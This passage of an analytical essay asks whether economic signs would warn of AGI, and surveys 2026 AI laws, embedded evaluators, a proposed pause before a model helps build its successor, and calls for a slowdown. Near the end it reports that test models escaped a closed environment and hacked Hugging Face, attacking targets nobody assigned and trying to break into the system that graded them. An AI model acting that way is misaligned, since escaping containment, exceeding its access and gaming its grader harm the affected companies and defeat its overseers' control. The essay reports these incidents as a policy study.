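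| Interest rates | Decades before, in principle | Inflation, government debt, central banks | Investors don't expect AGI, or see no way to profit from being right |

In 2026 several of these signs moved for more than one reason. RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026) quotes Michael Pearce, an economist at Oxford Economics, who credited the third quarter's growth partly to a "rampant AI boom". He expected growth to depend increasingly on investment in 2027, and named defence and inventories as causes alongside AI. Interest rates rose as war with Iran raised energy prices and tariffs raised other prices. In September the Federal Reserve raised rates for the first time in three years, according to Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026).

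Watching several signs together helps, but less than their number suggests, because they can share a cause. Building data centres raises investment, output, corporate borrowing and chip companies' sales, so all four can rise because five companies decide to build more. Falling junior hiring together with rising productivity in the same occupations would be better evidence, because a construction boom would not produce that combination.

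All six signs, except perhaps investment, could fail to reveal a developer that uses AI mainly to improve AI. Several people have therefore proposed watching AI developers directly.

### Laws that reach internal use

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, came into force in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check their claims.

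New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and legislators have amended it to match California's law more closely. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission is due to gain the power to fine their developers in August 2026.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts in January 2027 | In force |
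| Internal use | Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months | The same | Largely exempt if the developer never puts the model on the market |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | A voluntary code asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions |

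New York's RAISE Act requires developers' safety frameworks to address catastrophic risks from using a model in-house, including the risk that it gets around its overseers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Incident reports must also state whether internal use was involved, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But legislators dropped the outside audit requirement and whistleblower protection that earlier drafts contained, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports.

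These duties would give some officials an idea of what is happening inside a company, but they have three gaps as a warning of AGI. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a system it keeps in-house. The quarterly summaries go to a state office, not to the public. The summaries also concern catastrophic risk, so a company could truthfully report little risk while AI was tripling the speed of its research.

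Nobody has to report that speed. Cunningham and Whitfill have asked for figures on algorithmic progress and on how research spending is divided, which would address this directly, but none of the three laws requires them. *Trust but Verify* acknowledges that California will still have to respond to the possibility of AI that fully automates AI research.

The European rules have a different gap. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, which could be months before release and earlier than any economic sign. However, the Act governs models sold or offered in Europe and largely exempts research before that point, so a company that trained a model purely for its own research could probably keep it outside the rules.

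In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If Congress passed such a bill without its own rule for reporting internal use, officials would lose the quarterly summaries.

### Evaluators inside and a speed limit

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each leading developer give a team of outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once, and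 Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same.

Placing evaluators inside AI companies would deal with the problem that developers choose what to disclose. The evaluators could notice that a new system had left half the research staff with nothing to do, even if the quarterly accounts didn't show it. How much the public learned would depend on what the contract let the evaluators publish, and a company that invited them voluntarily could presumably ask them to leave.

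On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation and reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. His proposal would require developers to assess risks before training an advanced model or deploying it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). That would close the gap in the state laws, because the duty would begin before any customer used the model. Amodei also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed.

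His most unusual proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away. The comparison recalls Yudkowsky's uranium pile. The wait would limit self-improvement to between four and six rounds a year, however fast the AI worked. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

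The wait limits the feedback loop only if the new model is the main cause of the speed-up. Older models could keep helping with research during the wait, and improved versions of them might not count as new. The limit also depends on evaluators checking that companies observe the wait.

### What alarmed people in 2026

The first large calls for a slowdown also came in 2026, so they are a test of which signs people respond to. In June Anthropic asked developers to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case AI models began building their successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately.

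The signatories' reason was that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories did not mention output, jobs or revenue. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, read three claims into the letter, all about research inside the companies: that full automation of AI research is close, that it would be dangerous, and that being able to slow it down would help.

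An incident also helped. According to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that two of its test models had escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded them. He listed economic disruption among the general risks of AI, but not as a reason for changing his mind. He observed that the attack did minimal economic damage, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm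 could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth.

These people were therefore alarmed while American output was growing at an ordinary 2.2% a year. This supports part of Kokotajlo's 2020 argument, that warnings could come from accidents and from inside developers while growth stayed on trend. It is weaker evidence that the economic signs are useless, because the people who signed were unusually well placed to see the other signs, unlike a finance minister, who does not watch AI agents at work.

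There is also some reason to doubt their motives. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the view that Amodei's essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's share listing. The company's shares rose about 8% on the day it announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), so the announcement cost its shareholders nothing that day. But a delay gives rivals time to catch up, and marketing does not explain why more than a thousand employees of competing companies signed the same letter.

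### From noticing to acting

The July letter was partly an attempt to create the shared signal that Yudkowsky said in 2017 would never come. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed it, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

Common knowledge has not been enough to bring about a slowdown so far. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the industry increasingly agrees a slowdown may be necessary, but that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's essay, but according to Alberto, President Trump rejected the slowdown and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

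Legislation is slow even when politicians agree. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December, and it takes effect 19 months after it first passed. A capability measure that doubles every four months grows about 27-fold in that time. If a government waited for a three-point rise in growth and then took as long as New York did, its new rules would take effect about 26 months after the boom began. Davidson's median takeoff lasts 35 months, and growth may not pick up until well after the takeoff starts.

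Officials can move much faster when they already have the power to act. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its abilities similar to those of Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). The models' abilities prompted both decisions, and nobody had to wait for a change in the economy.

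An economic sign might still persuade people whom the engineers have not. Voters who lose their jobs have more influence on most governments than a letter from AI researchers. But they would probably ask for help with jobs, such as retraining or limits on layoffs, and none of that would slow research inside a developer. Fast growth might make action even harder, because a government whose economy had just grown 10% would have a strong reason to let AI development continue, especially if it feared that a rival's economy would soon grow as fast.
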